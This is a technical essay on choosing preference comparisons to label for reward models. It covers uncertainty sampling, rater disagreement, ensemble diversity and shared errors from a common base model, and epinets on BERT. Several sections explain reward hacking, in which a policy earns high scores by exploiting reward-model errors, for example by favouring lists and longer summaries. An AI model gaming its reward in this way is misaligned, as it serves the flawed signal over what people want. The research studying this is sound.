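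Noise also limits how much any choice of comparisons can save. Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *On the Relationship between Data Efficiency and Error for Uncertainty Sampling*, worked out the limit for logistic regression, a linear model that predicts probabilities. The information in a label is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which peaks at 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5. Uncertainty sampling collects all its labels near that peak, while random sampling collects the average of $p(1-p)$ over the whole pool. In a calibrated model, this average lies between half the error rate and the error rate itself. Random sampling therefore needs more labels by a factor of roughly

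$$\frac{1}{4\,\text{Err}} \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{1}{2\,\text{Err}}.$$

At an error rate of 5 percent, the factor is between 5 and 10. At the 38 percent error of Gleave and Irving's model, it is at most 1.3, which would save less than a quarter of the labels. Mussmann and Liang found the predicted pattern in 21 real datasets, with a correlation of 0.79 between the saving and the inverse of the error rate.

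The formula assumes a linear model with a very large number of labels, and it covers selection by uncertainty, not by disagreement. Still, it gives a reason to expect little from the uncertainty rule here, and it suggests that a stronger reward model would benefit more. Because raters disagree, even an ideal model would be wrong about 16 percent of the time, and at that error rate the factor would be roughly 1.5 to 3.

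People may have good reasons to disagree. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two datasets of responses to open-ended requests in which several raters had judged each comparison. Raters diverged on 39 percent of the comparisons in one dataset and 24 percent in the other, even though the researchers left out cases where everyone had at most a slight preference. They then read samples of these comparisons to find the causes, often more than one per comparison:

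| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

For instance, raters disagreed over two answers to whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, one 356 words long and the other 53. A rater who likes short answers may choose them every time. But a reward model with no information about the rater can't predict the label, so for that model the uncertainty is aleatoric.

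Zhang and colleagues also tested whether reward models' scores can identify comparisons that divide raters, and found that ordinary models' scores do not. One model trained on majority labels from HelpSteer2 scored the two responses 1.57 points apart on average when raters agreed on a winner, and 1.34 points apart when some raters strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other. When the researchers used a small score difference to predict that raters would split, ordinary reward models ranked a contested comparison above an agreed one between 40 and 49 percent of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Models trained on all the raters' labels to predict a range of scores for each response reached up to 65 percent.

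This complicates Gleave and Irving's explanation. If the predictions closest to 0.5 are not especially likely to involve contested comparisons, the uncertainty rule may not have sent raters many more toss-ups than random selection did. But Zhang and colleagues used a different dataset, made up of chat responses, and larger models. Some of the closest scores in their data went to pairs that most raters had called a tie, which would also be toss-ups if raters had to pick one. Contested labels also have some value. Stiennon and colleagues found that low-confidence labels improved the reward model less than confident ones, but that leaving them out made it worse.

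Zhou and Biyik ran a more direct test by changing the source of the labels. In the runs where information gain beat random selection, the labels came from a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. With crowdsourced human labels for the same kind of task, none of the five methods beat random selection. Zhou and Biyik suspect that different raters applied different standards. Poor reward models may also have contributed, since none of the methods fitted the human labels well. Similarity inherited from a base model can't explain the failure, because the reward models were small networks for control tasks and shared no pretrained language model.

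*Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (2026) reports a related failure in classifying emotions in text, a task on which people often disagree. Selection by BALD collapsed, while entropy and random selection remained stable. BALD is designed to subtract aleatoric uncertainty, so that subtraction can evidently go wrong when labels are subjective.

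Rater noise is not the only possible cause, however. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used reward models and GPT-5 models as simulated raters and still found a negligible gain over random selection when training policies with DPO. It did not use an ensemble either. Its selection rule chose the prompts with the most varied policy responses, then the pairs with the largest difference in implied reward. The paper's proposed explanation is that a pretrained model needs little steering and its own responses already make good training data, so a random sample is hard to improve on. The same could be true of reward models for summaries.

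### Members that start from the same weights

Gleave and Irving mainly suspected that the ensemble members were too similar. Starting from a pretrained model reduces the number of labels needed because the network already represents language well, and fine-tuning changes it only slightly. They conjectured that starting this way also reduces variety among the members.

This explanation would account for both the calibrated predictions and the weak correlation, because an error inherited from the base model would appear in every member. But neither experiment tested it, since that would have required members built from separately pretrained language models. Gleave and Irving recommend this as future work, along with pretraining methods that represent uncertainty from the start. The members were not identical, however. Stiennon and colleagues found that the random head and the order of the data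 affected their reward models enough that it was worth training three to ten of each and keeping the best.

Disagreement can still be useful when the models all start from the same one. Osband and colleagues needed clearly fewer labels when they used uncertainty estimates built on a single pretrained BERT model, though their task was text classification. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared four uncertainty methods for reward models and found them similarly well calibrated, but none was consistently best at being confident when right and unsure when wrong. Methods that put small heads on a frozen backbone did much better when the backbone had already been trained as a reward model than when it was a general language model.

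Gleave and Irving also extended the upward trend from 3 to 42 members and thought that thousands might be enough, perhaps simulated by a hypermodel, a network that turns random noise into the weights of another network. Part of the trend comes from a reduction in noise when measuring the variance. If the members' predictions are roughly normally distributed, the variance calculated from $M$ of them has a relative standard error of $\sqrt{2/(M-1)}$, which is 100 percent for three members, 22 percent for 42 and 4 percent for 1,000. Most of this noise is therefore gone by 42 members, and a larger ensemble would mainly measure the same disagreement more precisely. It would still miss any error that all its members share. Finding out how common such errors are requires comparing reward models that start from the same base model with ones that don't.

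## How much reward models trained from one base model disagree

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) made that comparison in *Helping or Herding?* by pretraining their own language models. They mainly studied reward hacking, in which the policy earns high scores by exploiting the reward model's errors instead of writing better responses. Their results also matter for choosing comparisons, because disagreement doesn't reveal errors that all the reward models in an ensemble share.

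### Twenty-five reward models for each task

Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The five differed only in their random seed, which determined the starting weights and the sample of web text used for training. For each task, the researchers then fine-tuned each model five times with different seeds, producing 25 reward models per size. Two tasks used human comparisons, one of Reddit summaries and one of replies from an AI assistant. In the third, the reward model judged whether a summary was factually consistent with a news article.

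All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on held-out data. At the largest size, they averaged 71.4 percent on the Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The effect of pretraining appeared when the researchers sampled new responses from a policy and checked how often two reward models gave the highest score to the same one:

| Task and model size | Same pretraining, 2 responses | Different pretraining, 2 responses | Same pretraining, 16 responses | Different pretraining, 16 responses |
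|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million | 90% | 81% | 70% | 45% |
| Summaries, 770 million | 89% | 78% | 65% | 39% |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 86% | 78% | 57% | 40% |
| Assistant, 220 million | 89% | 81% | 62% | 41% |
| Assistant, 770 million | 87% | 81% | 58% | 41% |
| Assistant, 3 billion | 86% | 81% | 55% | 44% |

Given two responses, reward models trained from the same pretrained model disagreed about which was better 10 to 14 percent of the time, compared with 19 to 22 percent for those trained from different pretrained models. Separate pretraining therefore increased disagreement by a factor of 1.3 to 2. The gap was smaller for larger models, especially on the assistant task, and it is unclear how large it would be for models with far more than 3 billion parameters.

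Two good reward models will agree when both are right, so agreement alone doesn't prove that they share errors. Best-of-n sampling gives better evidence. The policy generates n responses, and a reward model selects the one it scores highest, which tends to be one it overrates. Other reward models can then score the same response. When selecting from 64 summaries, the 3-billion-parameter models gave their own selections an average score of 2.88. Models with the same pretraining gave those summaries an average of 2.63, and models with different pretraining gave them 2.35.

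The separately pretrained models showed an overestimate of 0.53 points. The models with the same pretraining showed 0.25 points of it, or 47 percent. With the largest number of responses tested, this share ranged from 27 to 59 percent across both human-preference tasks and all three sizes. An ensemble built on one base model would not detect the rest of the overestimate. It would also not detect any error common to all five pretrained models, which these figures can't measure.

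### What the ensembles did against reward hacking

The researchers next used ensembles of five reward models to choose responses. They measured how often the chosen response beat one from the original policy, using a larger reward model trained on the same data as the judge. For summaries, with 64 candidates and the largest ensemble members, the win rate was 85.3 percent for a single reward model, 87.3 percent for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 90.0 percent for one with separate pretraining. For the assistant, with 32 candidates, the corresponding win rates were 77.9, 80.5 and 81.6 percent. When the judge was instead a version of Google's PaLM 2 that had not seen the preference data, separate pretraining still had an advantage for summaries, but the two kinds of ensemble did not differ significantly for the assistant.

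Reinforcement learning moves the policy further from its starting point, which creates more opportunity for reward hacking. In many runs, the evaluator's score fell while the policy improved on its training objective. This was most common with single reward models, still common with ensembles whose members shared pretraining, and least common with ensembles whose members were pretrained separately. On the factual-consistency task, the two kinds of ensemble did about equally well, probably because every reward model gave high scores to very short summaries.

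Some errors remained even when the reward models were pretrained separately. After reinforcement learning, about half of the assistant's replies were lists, although lists made up only about 8 percent of both the preferred and the rejected replies in the training data. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the posts. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between better and worse responses, but that all members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from the training data.

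Labeling a few pairs that compare a list with a paragraph might correct the first of these errors. But if every ensemble member gives the list a high probability of winning, the variance of their predictions is close to zero, and a disagreement rule will rank those pairs near the bottom.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, were more optimistic, even though their ensemble members had less reason to differ. They trained all five members on the same comparisons with the same settings, varying only the starting weights of the head and the order of the data. The members had between 7 million and 1.3 billion parameters, and a reward model with 7 billion parameters simulated the rater. In some experiments, the researchers flipped 25 percent of the labels to imitate disagreement among people.

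One study compared three ways of combining the scores from an ensemble of reward models: averaging them, taking the lowest, and subtracting a penalty proportional to their variance from the average. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses, all three gave better final results than a single reward model, by up to about 30 percent with clean labels and 75 percent with noisy ones. With noisy labels, however, quality eventually declined under averaging but not under the other two methods, so disagreement partly indicated which responses the ensemble overrated. In reinforcement learning, those two methods also needed a small penalty for drifting from the original policy to prevent a decline.

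These results show that random heads and data order can produce useful disagreement, but they are weaker evidence about errors the members share. The simulated rater was itself a reward model built on a language model, so it may have had some of the same biases as the members. If it also overrated lists, for example, more lists would have counted as an improvement in the experiment.

### What a reward model keeps from its base model

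The five T5 models had the same architecture and were trained on text from the same collection. Base models from different companies differ in more ways, and some of these differences persist after preference training. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied ten leading reward models, some built on Google's Gemma and others on Meta's Llama. The models scored single words as answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

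Earlier work with the same method compared two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", while the Llama-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "Freedom". Across ten reward models, the choice of base model explained 27 percent of the variance in how much their vocabulary rankings differed. Christian and colleagues found a similar pattern in the probabilities that Gemma and Llama gave to these kinds of words before any preference training.

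They then trained their own reward models on Gemma and Llama with identical data and settings. The Llama model ranked words about individual achievement higher, and the Gemma model ranked words about relationships higher. The gap was widest at the start, narrowed over the first few thousand training steps and then stayed about the same, even with 77,000 comparisons. Runs with other amounts of data suggested that mitigating the difference takes about 100,000 comparisons or more. Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both after that many comparisons.

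One-word answers about values are a narrow test, and preferring love to freedom is not an error. But if the same labels lead to different rankings, the labels are not enough to determine which ranking raters would prefer. This is epistemic uncertainty, and an ensemble of five reward models all built on Llama would show little of it. The problem is probably worse in active learning, which often uses far fewer labels (Gleave and Irving's runs stopped at 4,096).

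Members that share a frozen backbone have even less room to differ. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten heads on a frozen Gemma model with about two billion parameters. The heads have 20,480 trainable parameters in total, or 2,048 each. A linear head multiplies each feature in the backbone's output by a weight and adds up the results. If the two responses have features $z_1$ and $z_2$, member $m$ with weights $\theta_m$ predicts a score difference of

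$$\theta_m \cdot (z_1 - z_2).$$

If the backbone produces the same features for a correct answer and a subtly wrong one, every possible head gives both answers the same score. All ten members then predict a 0.5 probability that the correct answer is preferred, so they show no disagreement, however many labels they were trained on.

*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) measured a similar effect in robotics by comparing five heads on a shared network with five separately trained networks, all predicting a robot's movements. The separate networks' ratio of error to spread was better by a factor of 2.0, but they also had 3.5 times as many parameters and saw the data in different orders, so sharing may explain only part of the difference. According to the companion paper, *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026), even the separate networks were far too confident.

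### Why a shared error produces no disagreement

Suppose $K$ members estimate the difference in score between two responses, and member $m$'s estimate is wrong by $e_m$. This error can be split into a part $g$ that all members share and a part $u_m$ that is specific to one member:

$$e_m = g + u_m.$$

Assume that the parts are independent and average zero. If each member's error has variance $s^2$ and any two members' errors have correlation $c$, then $g$ has variance $cs^2$ and each $u_m$ has variance $(1-c)s^2$. The shared part moves every estimate by the same amount, so it cancels when the members are compared with their own average. The expected disagreement, measured by the sample variance, is therefore

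$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{m=1}^{K}(e_m-\bar e)^2\right] = (1-c)s^2.$$

Averaging the members reduces the individual part of the error by a factor of $K$ but leaves the shared part unchanged:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\bar e^{\,2}\big] = cs^2 + \frac{(1-c)s^2}{K}.$$

With five members and $s = 1$, the results are:

| Correlation of errors | Expected disagreement | Squared error of the average | Equivalent number of independent members |
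|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.92 | 1.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.44 | 2.3 |

The more similar members disagree one seventh as much and have about twice the error. If the correlation were 0.9, even 1,000 members would leave a squared error of 0.90.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, derive a more general version and prove that the shared part can't be determined from the scores alone. For example, if every member scores lists one point too high, the scores are the same as they would be if raters valued lists one point more and the members were right. Only outside information, such as human labels, can distinguish the two cases.

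Selection can still be useful when disagreement is low, because an acquisition function only needs to put comparisons in the right order. If the correlation is 0.9 for every comparison, disagreement is $0.1s^2$ and the squared error is $0.92s^2$, so ranking by either gives the same order. A small disagreement is also not necessarily harder to measure, since for normally distributed errors the relative precision depends only on the number of members.

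The ranking goes wrong when the correlation varies between comparisons. Suppose comparison A has $s^2 = 1$ and a correlation of 0.9, while comparison B has $s^2 = 0.25$ and a correlation of 0.3. The expected disagreement is 0.10 for A and 0.175 for B, so the rule tends to choose B for labeling, even though the ensemble's expected squared error is 0.92 on A and 0.11 on B.

Comparisons like A probably include those where members inherited a preference from their base model or learned the same shortcut, such as favoring lists. Random selection picks these comparisons as often as they occur in the pool, which may be one reason it is hard to beat. For summaries, Gleave and Irving found a correlation of at most 0.36, which suggests that disagreement only weakly indicated the right order.

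### Ways to make members differ

Of the remedies, separate pretraining has the most direct evidence, but it also takes the most compute because every ensemble member needs its own pretrained model. Eisenstein and colleagues released their 15 pretrained T5 models so others can build such ensembles without repeating the pretraining, though the largest has only 3 billion parameters.

Combining existing base models from different developers is cheaper, but it doesn't guarantee independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same wrong answer, especially if they share a developer or architecture or are similar in size. More accurate models also had more correlated errors.

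In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured how strongly errors correlate between language models that judge which of two responses is better. Two judges fine-tuned from the same Qwen model with different seeds had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. However, the average was higher, at 0.56, among three frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, each of which was right more than 90 percent of the time. In the main group of smaller open models, errors were more similar within a model family than across families on one dataset, but less similar on another.

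Mixing frontier models with weaker ones gave the most independent errors. This independence is of limited use for choosing comparisons to label, because a strong and a weak judge will often disagree because the weak one is wrong. A label on such a comparison mostly corrects the weak judge, since the strong one already predicts the label correctly. These judges also output verdicts rather than scores, so the exact correlations may not apply to reward models.

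Afrin and Shihab tested four reward models from three model families and found that they were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. This probably understates their independence, because the researchers measured errors against the scores of another reward model, whose own mistakes look like errors shared by all four.

Another approach is to keep one base model and train the reward models to differ. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) did this in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*. They used low-rank adapters, which add a small trainable correction to a language model's frozen weights. The correction is the product of two narrow matrices, $BA$. Since $B$ starts at zero, every adapter initially leaves the base model unchanged, and the researchers observed that ordinary adapter ensembles gave poor uncertainty estimates.

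Zhai and colleagues therefore stacked the members' $A$ matrices and added a term to the training objective that favors rows pointing in different directions. They measured this by dividing the stacked matrix's nuclear norm, which is the sum of its singular values, by the matrix's overall size. If two members each have one row of length 1, this ratio is 1 when the rows are identical and 1.41 when they are at right angles.

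The gains in accuracy were small. On assistant replies, with Llama 2 as the base, a single fully fine-tuned reward model reached 68.5 percent, an ordinary ensemble of five adapters 71.0 percent and the diversified ensemble 72.0 percent. On Reddit summaries, with a much smaller base model, both ensembles reached 69.7 percent. The uncertainty estimates improved more clearly. As the policy drifted from its starting point, the ordinary ensemble's uncertainty rose so early that it was barely lower for good responses than for later, over-optimized ones, while the diversified ensemble's rose more gradually.

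Members with different weights don't necessarily disagree where they are wrong. In the formulas above, adding random noise to each member would lower the correlation and increase disagreement without changing the shared error. Diversity helps only if the members give different plausible answers to questions that the labels leave open.

Simpler methods also keep some variety among the reward models. *RewardUQ* trained its ensembles of heads with a penalty for moving too far from their random starting weights, an idea related to the randomized prior networks that Osband and colleagues used with BERT. When the base was a general language model, ensembles of adapters did better than ensembles of heads on a frozen backbone. But the choice and size of the base model mattered more than the method for estimating uncertainty.

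Most of these studies aimed to prevent reward hacking or improve uncertainty estimates, and did not test whether the extra disagreement leads to better choices of comparisons to label. Afrin and Shihab ran a small trial that used disagreement to select training data for DPO, but three random seeds were too few to establish a benefit or rule one out.

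## Epistemic neural networks on BERT

Gleave and Irving doubted that models fine-tuned from a single pretrained network could produce useful uncertainty estimates. In November 2022, eight months after their paper, Osband and colleagues at DeepMind, including Irving, reported a case where such models did. They fine-tuned BERT, a small language model from Google, to classify text, and used uncertainty estimates to choose its training examples. This matched ordinary fine-tuning with about half as many labels.

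The main method used a new kind of network to estimate uncertainty. But ordinary ensembles also reduced the number of labels needed, so the new network can't be the whole reason for the better result.

### A network with a random input

An ordinary neural network with weights $\theta$ computes an output $f_\theta(x)$ from an input $x$. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen et al., 2021) introduced the epistemic neural network (ENN), which takes a second input $z$, the epistemic index, and computes $f_\theta(x,z)$. The index comes from a fixed probability distribution $P_Z$ and carries no information about $x$. Drawing $z$ repeatedly for the same $x$ gives a range of predictions, and their spread represents epistemic uncertainty. If the output doesn't change with $z$, the network represents all its uncertainty as aleatoric.

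An ensemble of $K$ networks with weights $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_K$ fits this definition. The index is a random whole number from 1 to $K$, and it picks the member that makes the prediction:

$$f_\theta(x,z) = f_{\theta_z}(x), \qquad z \sim \text{Unif}\{1,\dots,K\}.$$

The acquisition functions carry over with an average over $z$ in place of the average over members. For a task with several classes $c$, the variance rule adds up the variances of the class probabilities:

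$$g(x) = \sum_c \mathbb{E}_z\big[(p(c \mid x,z) - \bar p(c \mid x))^2\big].$$

Running many large networks is expensive, so Osband and colleagues added a small network, the epinet, to a single large one:

$$f_\theta(x,z) = \mu_\zeta(x) + \sigma_\eta\big(\text{sg}[\phi_\zeta(x)],\, z\big).$$

Here $\mu_\zeta(x)$ is BERT's usual output, one score per class, and $\phi_\zeta(x)$ is the features in its final hidden layer. The epinet $\sigma_\eta$ turns these features and the index $z$ into an adjustment to each score. The symbol sg ("stop gradient") means that training treats the features as constants when it adjusts the epinet, so the epinet's errors do not change BERT. BERT still learns through its own output. BERT processes each text only once, and only the epinet runs again for each new $z$.

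In the BERT experiments, $z$ consisted of ten numbers from a standard normal distribution, and the epinet had the form

$$\sigma_\eta(\phi,z) = \big(h_\eta(\phi,z) + \lambda\, h^P(\phi,z)\big)^{\top} z.$$

The network $h_\eta$ has layers of 50 units and outputs ten numbers for each class. For three classes, it has roughly 40,000 trainable weights, compared with more than 100 million in BERT. If the ten numbers for a class, $v$, did not depend on $z$, and the second network, $h^P$, were left out, the adjustment $v^\top z$ would be normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation equal to the length of $v$. A length of 0.1 would barely change a prediction, while a length of 3 could easily reverse it. Because $h_\eta$ also receives $z$, it can represent more complicated distributions.

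### Fixed prior networks

The second network, $h^P$, is a prior network. It has the same form as $h_\eta$, but its weights are random and training never changes them. The constant $\lambda$ sets its strength. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) had proposed the idea for ensembles. Each ensemble member is the sum of a trainable network and its own fixed random network, and training fits the sum to the data.

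Suppose the prior networks of three members output 2, −1 and 0.5 for an input whose correct output in the training data is 1. The trainable parts learn to output −1, 2 and 0.5, so all three sums equal 1 and the disagreement disappears. On an input unlike anything in the data, the trainable parts have not learned to cancel the random outputs, so the members still disagree.

Ordinary ensembles have no such guarantee. If an agent has never received a reward, every member may learn to predict zero everywhere, even in places the agent has never visited. Different starting weights are supposed to prevent this, but training can erase their effect even where there are no data.

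For linear models with normally distributed noise, the method gives exactly the right spread. Draw prior weights $\tilde\theta$ from a normal distribution with variance $\lambda_0$, add noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to each label to get $\tilde y_i$, and compute

$$\tilde\theta + \arg\min_\theta \left[\sum_i \big(\tilde y_i - x_i^\top(\tilde\theta + \theta)\big)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda_0}\|\theta\|^2\right].$$

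The result is a random draw from the distribution that Bayes' rule gives for the weights, given the data. With a single weight, every $x_i$ equal to 1 and both variances equal to 1, the variance across draws falls from 1 with no labels to 0.1 with nine and 0.01 with 99. *Epistemic Neural Networks* proves a similar result for a linear epinet as the number of entries in $z$ grows, but neither proof covers a network like BERT.

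*RewardUQ* penalized weights for moving away from their random starting values. In the linear case, this is equivalent to using separate prior networks, but Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer found that the separate networks worked significantly better in deep reinforcement learning.

### Scoring several predictions together

An uncertainty estimate needs a test that ordinary accuracy can't provide. Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *The Neural Testbed*, explain the problem with two coins. One is fair, and the other has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability. The best prediction for a single flip is 50 percent heads for both coins, but the best predictions for two flips differ:

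| Two flips of the same coin | Fair coin | Coin with identical sides |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Heads, tails | 0.25 | 0 |
| Tails, heads | 0.25 | 0 |
| Tails, tails | 0.25 | 0.5 |

A prediction about several labels at once is a joint prediction. An ENN makes one by keeping $z$ the same for all the inputs, multiplying the probabilities of the labels, and then averaging over $z$:

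$$P(y_1,\dots,y_\tau) = \mathbb{E}_z\left[\prod_{t=1}^{\tau} p(y_t \mid x_t, z)\right].$$

The joint prediction loss is the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to the labels that occurred. Over ten flips of the coin with identical sides, a model that treats the flips as independent has a loss of 6.9, while the best possible prediction has a loss of 0.69. On the first flip alone, both have a loss of 0.69.

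With two labels for one comparison, the joint prediction depends directly on the ensemble's disagreement. The predicted probability that two raters both choose the first response is

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_m p_m^2 = \bar p^{\,2} + \text{Variance}.$$

Five members that all predict 0.5 give this outcome a probability of 0.25. Members that predict 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5 give it 0.378, because their disagreement makes the first rater's answer informative about the second's. The joint loss is low only if the two answers are related as the ensemble predicts. It can therefore reveal errors that all members share, as well as unjustified disagreement among them.

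*The Neural Testbed* generates simple classification problems from random neural networks with two inputs and compares methods on them. Dropout, one of the methods, switches off random parts of a single network and treats the resulting variants like ensemble members. The losses below measure the gap from predictions made with full knowledge of the generating network:

| Method | Accuracy | Loss on one label | Loss on ten labels together |
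|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 79.3% | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Dropout | 79.3% | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| Ordinary ensemble | 79.2% | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Ensemble with prior networks | 79.0% | 0.129 | 1.015 |

Prior networks reduced the joint loss by a quarter without improving the single predictions, and they helped most when training examples were few. The joint loss, unlike the loss on single labels, also correlated strongly with the quality of decisions in a task where an agent had to find the most rewarding of 1,000 actions. In *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023), the quality of joint predictions also correlated with the quality of decisions in reinforcement learning. But the testbed's problems are small and artificial, and *Promises and Pitfalls of the Linearized Laplace in Bayesian Optimization* (2023) describes the testbed as a sanity check.

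With text or images, ten inputs drawn at random usually have so little in common that knowing one label barely helps predict another. The joint loss is then no more informative than the ordinary loss. In *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning*, Osband, Wen and colleagues (2022) therefore draw two inputs and fill the ten places by choosing between them at random, a method they call dyadic sampling. One input would not be enough, because a model that ignores its input could then get a perfect score. They acknowledge that some bad models could still pass with two.

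On ten real datasets, the methods' joint losses correlated at 0.94 with their losses on the testbed. None of these datasets involved language models. The test also reused the same recorded label whenever an input was repeated. That makes sense for a picture of a digit, but with human preferences it would treat each rater's choice as the answer everyone would give. A test on preference data would need several independent labels per comparison or a simulated rater.

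*Epistemic Neural Networks* used dyadic sampling on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. A pretrained network with an epinet had a much lower joint loss than an ensemble of 100 networks, and fewer parameters than two networks from the ensemble. It was about as accurate as the pretrained network alone.

### Half the labels on language tasks

Osband and colleagues ran the BERT experiments on the eight classification tasks in GLUE, a benchmark of language understanding. The largest is MNLI, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. At each training step, the researchers drew 40 candidates at random, scored them with an acquisition function, and trained on the top four, revealing the labels of any they had not used before.

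They compared this with a strong baseline, BERT trained separately on random subsets of each dataset. The subsets came in 12 sizes, from 1 to 100 percent of the data. For each size, they tried 18 combinations of batch size and learning rate, then kept the best combination and stopping point in hindsight. They scored each method by the number of labels it needed to match this baseline's accuracy on the full dataset.

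The epinet needed about half the labels, both on MNLI and on average across the eight tasks. Selection by variance and by BALD gave nearly indistinguishable results. The other rules they tried were entropy and margin, which picks the examples with the smallest gap between the two most probable classes. The results on MNLI depended on both the rule and the network:

| Network | Selection rule | Result on MNLI |
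|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | Entropy or margin | Sometimes faster at first, but never reached the baseline |
| BERT with epinet | Random | Did not reach the baseline in one pass |
| BERT with epinet | Entropy or margin | Beat the baseline |
| BERT with epinet | Variance | Best result, with half the labels |
| Ensemble | Variance | Reached the baseline with fewer labels |
| Dropout | Variance | Reached the baseline with fewer labels |

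When Osband and colleagues trained the epinet on the same random subsets as the baseline, with the same tuning, it was no more accurate than ordinary BERT. Its advantage therefore came from choosing examples, not from the extra weights.

Ensembles and dropout also saved labels on BERT, which is harder to reconcile with the joint-prediction test because both were barely better than a single network on the testbed. The joint loss correctly predicted the epinet's advantage, but a poor joint loss evidently doesn't rule out useful selection. Dropout's result is especially surprising because its spread need not shrink as data accumulate. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer prove that training on many copies of a dataset gives the same dropout distribution as training on one.

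Kubík, Šuppa and Takáč (2025), in *Enhancing BERT Fine-Tuning for Sentiment Analysis in Lower-Resourced Languages*, report smaller gains. They used epinets with BERT models for Slovak, Maltese, Icelandic and Turkish and found very small differences between entropy, BALD and variance. On Turkish, ordinary fine-tuning scored 91.06 on F1, a measure of classification quality. Entropy selection with an epinet scored 91.14 and BALD without one scored 91.15, each using more than 96 percent of the data. Repeatedly grouping similar texts and sampling from every group raised the score to 91.85.

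### Why the result differs from the one on summaries

Osband and colleagues did not test their methods on human preferences, and nobody ran the two sets of methods on the same data. The following explanations are therefore inferences from differences between the experiments.

An obvious difference is that preferences between summaries are noisy, whereas Osband and colleagues describe MNLI as a dataset without noisy labels. They use this lack of noise to explain why choosing examples by entropy worked with the epinet. But they also suggest that the same method stalled with ordinary BERT because it selected potentially noisy examples. If the labels are clean, that failure must have another cause.

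BERT models of this size get about 84 percent of MNLI examples right. At that accuracy, Mussmann and Liang's formula predicts that active selection will cut the number of labels needed by a factor of about 1.5 to 3, a larger saving than it predicts for Gleave and Irving's less accurate reward model. The observed factor of two is within that range, but the formula would also have predicted a saving for entropy selection with ordinary BERT.

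Ensemble design alone probably can't explain the difference. Osband and colleagues describe members that branch off from BERT's final hidden layer. These members can disagree less than Gleave and Irving's separately fine-tuned networks, so they should have done worse. But Osband and colleagues also say that the ensemble takes much more compute to run than the epinet. That would fit separate networks better, so the exact design is unclear. Either way, the members started from one pretrained model, and their disagreement was still useful.

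Tuning may have mattered more. Osband and colleagues tried five dropout rates on MNLI, and only one reached the baseline with all three random seeds. They also tried ensembles of 1, 3, 10 and 30 members and chose 10 because it needed the fewest labels. Tuning and testing on the same task may make the MNLI results look better than they should, but the epinet also saved labels on average across the other seven tasks, where Osband and colleagues kept the same settings. In a new project, trying several settings could use up many of the labels saved.

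The two experiments also measured different parts of the learning curve. Gleave and Irving labeled only a small part of their pool, while the BERT result concerns the accuracy that random selection reaches with the whole dataset. The curve is usually flat there, so a small gain in accuracy corresponds to a large saving in labels. Stricter selection does not explain the BERT result, since the BERT procedure picked one candidate in ten and Gleave and Irving picked one in 16.

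The BERT procedure also kept choosing which examples to train on after it had revealed their labels, whereas Gleave and Irving replayed all their chosen labels in random order. Some of the gain may therefore have come from spending more training steps on difficult examples. This could also explain why the epinet ended up more accurate than the baseline when training continued on the full dataset. Testing this explanation would require collecting labels with the epinet and then training an ordinary BERT model on them in random order.

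Later evidence suggests that noisy preferences don't by themselves prevent useful uncertainty estimates. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) trained reward models on 40,000 labels from a simulated rater that gave the same answer twice only 62 percent of the time on average, about the rate expected for a comparison that splits raters 75 to 25. An ensemble of ten small networks on top of a frozen language model predicted single labels about as well as one such network, but had a much lower loss when predicting several labels jointly.

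## Avoiding redundant comparisons

In 2024, Melo and colleagues used the same summary comparisons as Gleave and Irving and found a way to train with fewer labels. On Reddit posts, choosing comparisons by disagreement alone again did no better than choosing at random. Their method, BAL-PM, did better by also favoring posts unlike those already labeled, which reduces the redundancy that arises when researchers collect labels in batches.

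### Near-duplicates in a batch

BALD scores each comparison separately. This would be enough if the ensemble retrained after every label, because each label would reduce the disagreement on similar comparisons and lower their rank. In a batch, the scores stay fixed until all the labels arrive, so near-duplicates of a high-scoring comparison keep their high scores too.

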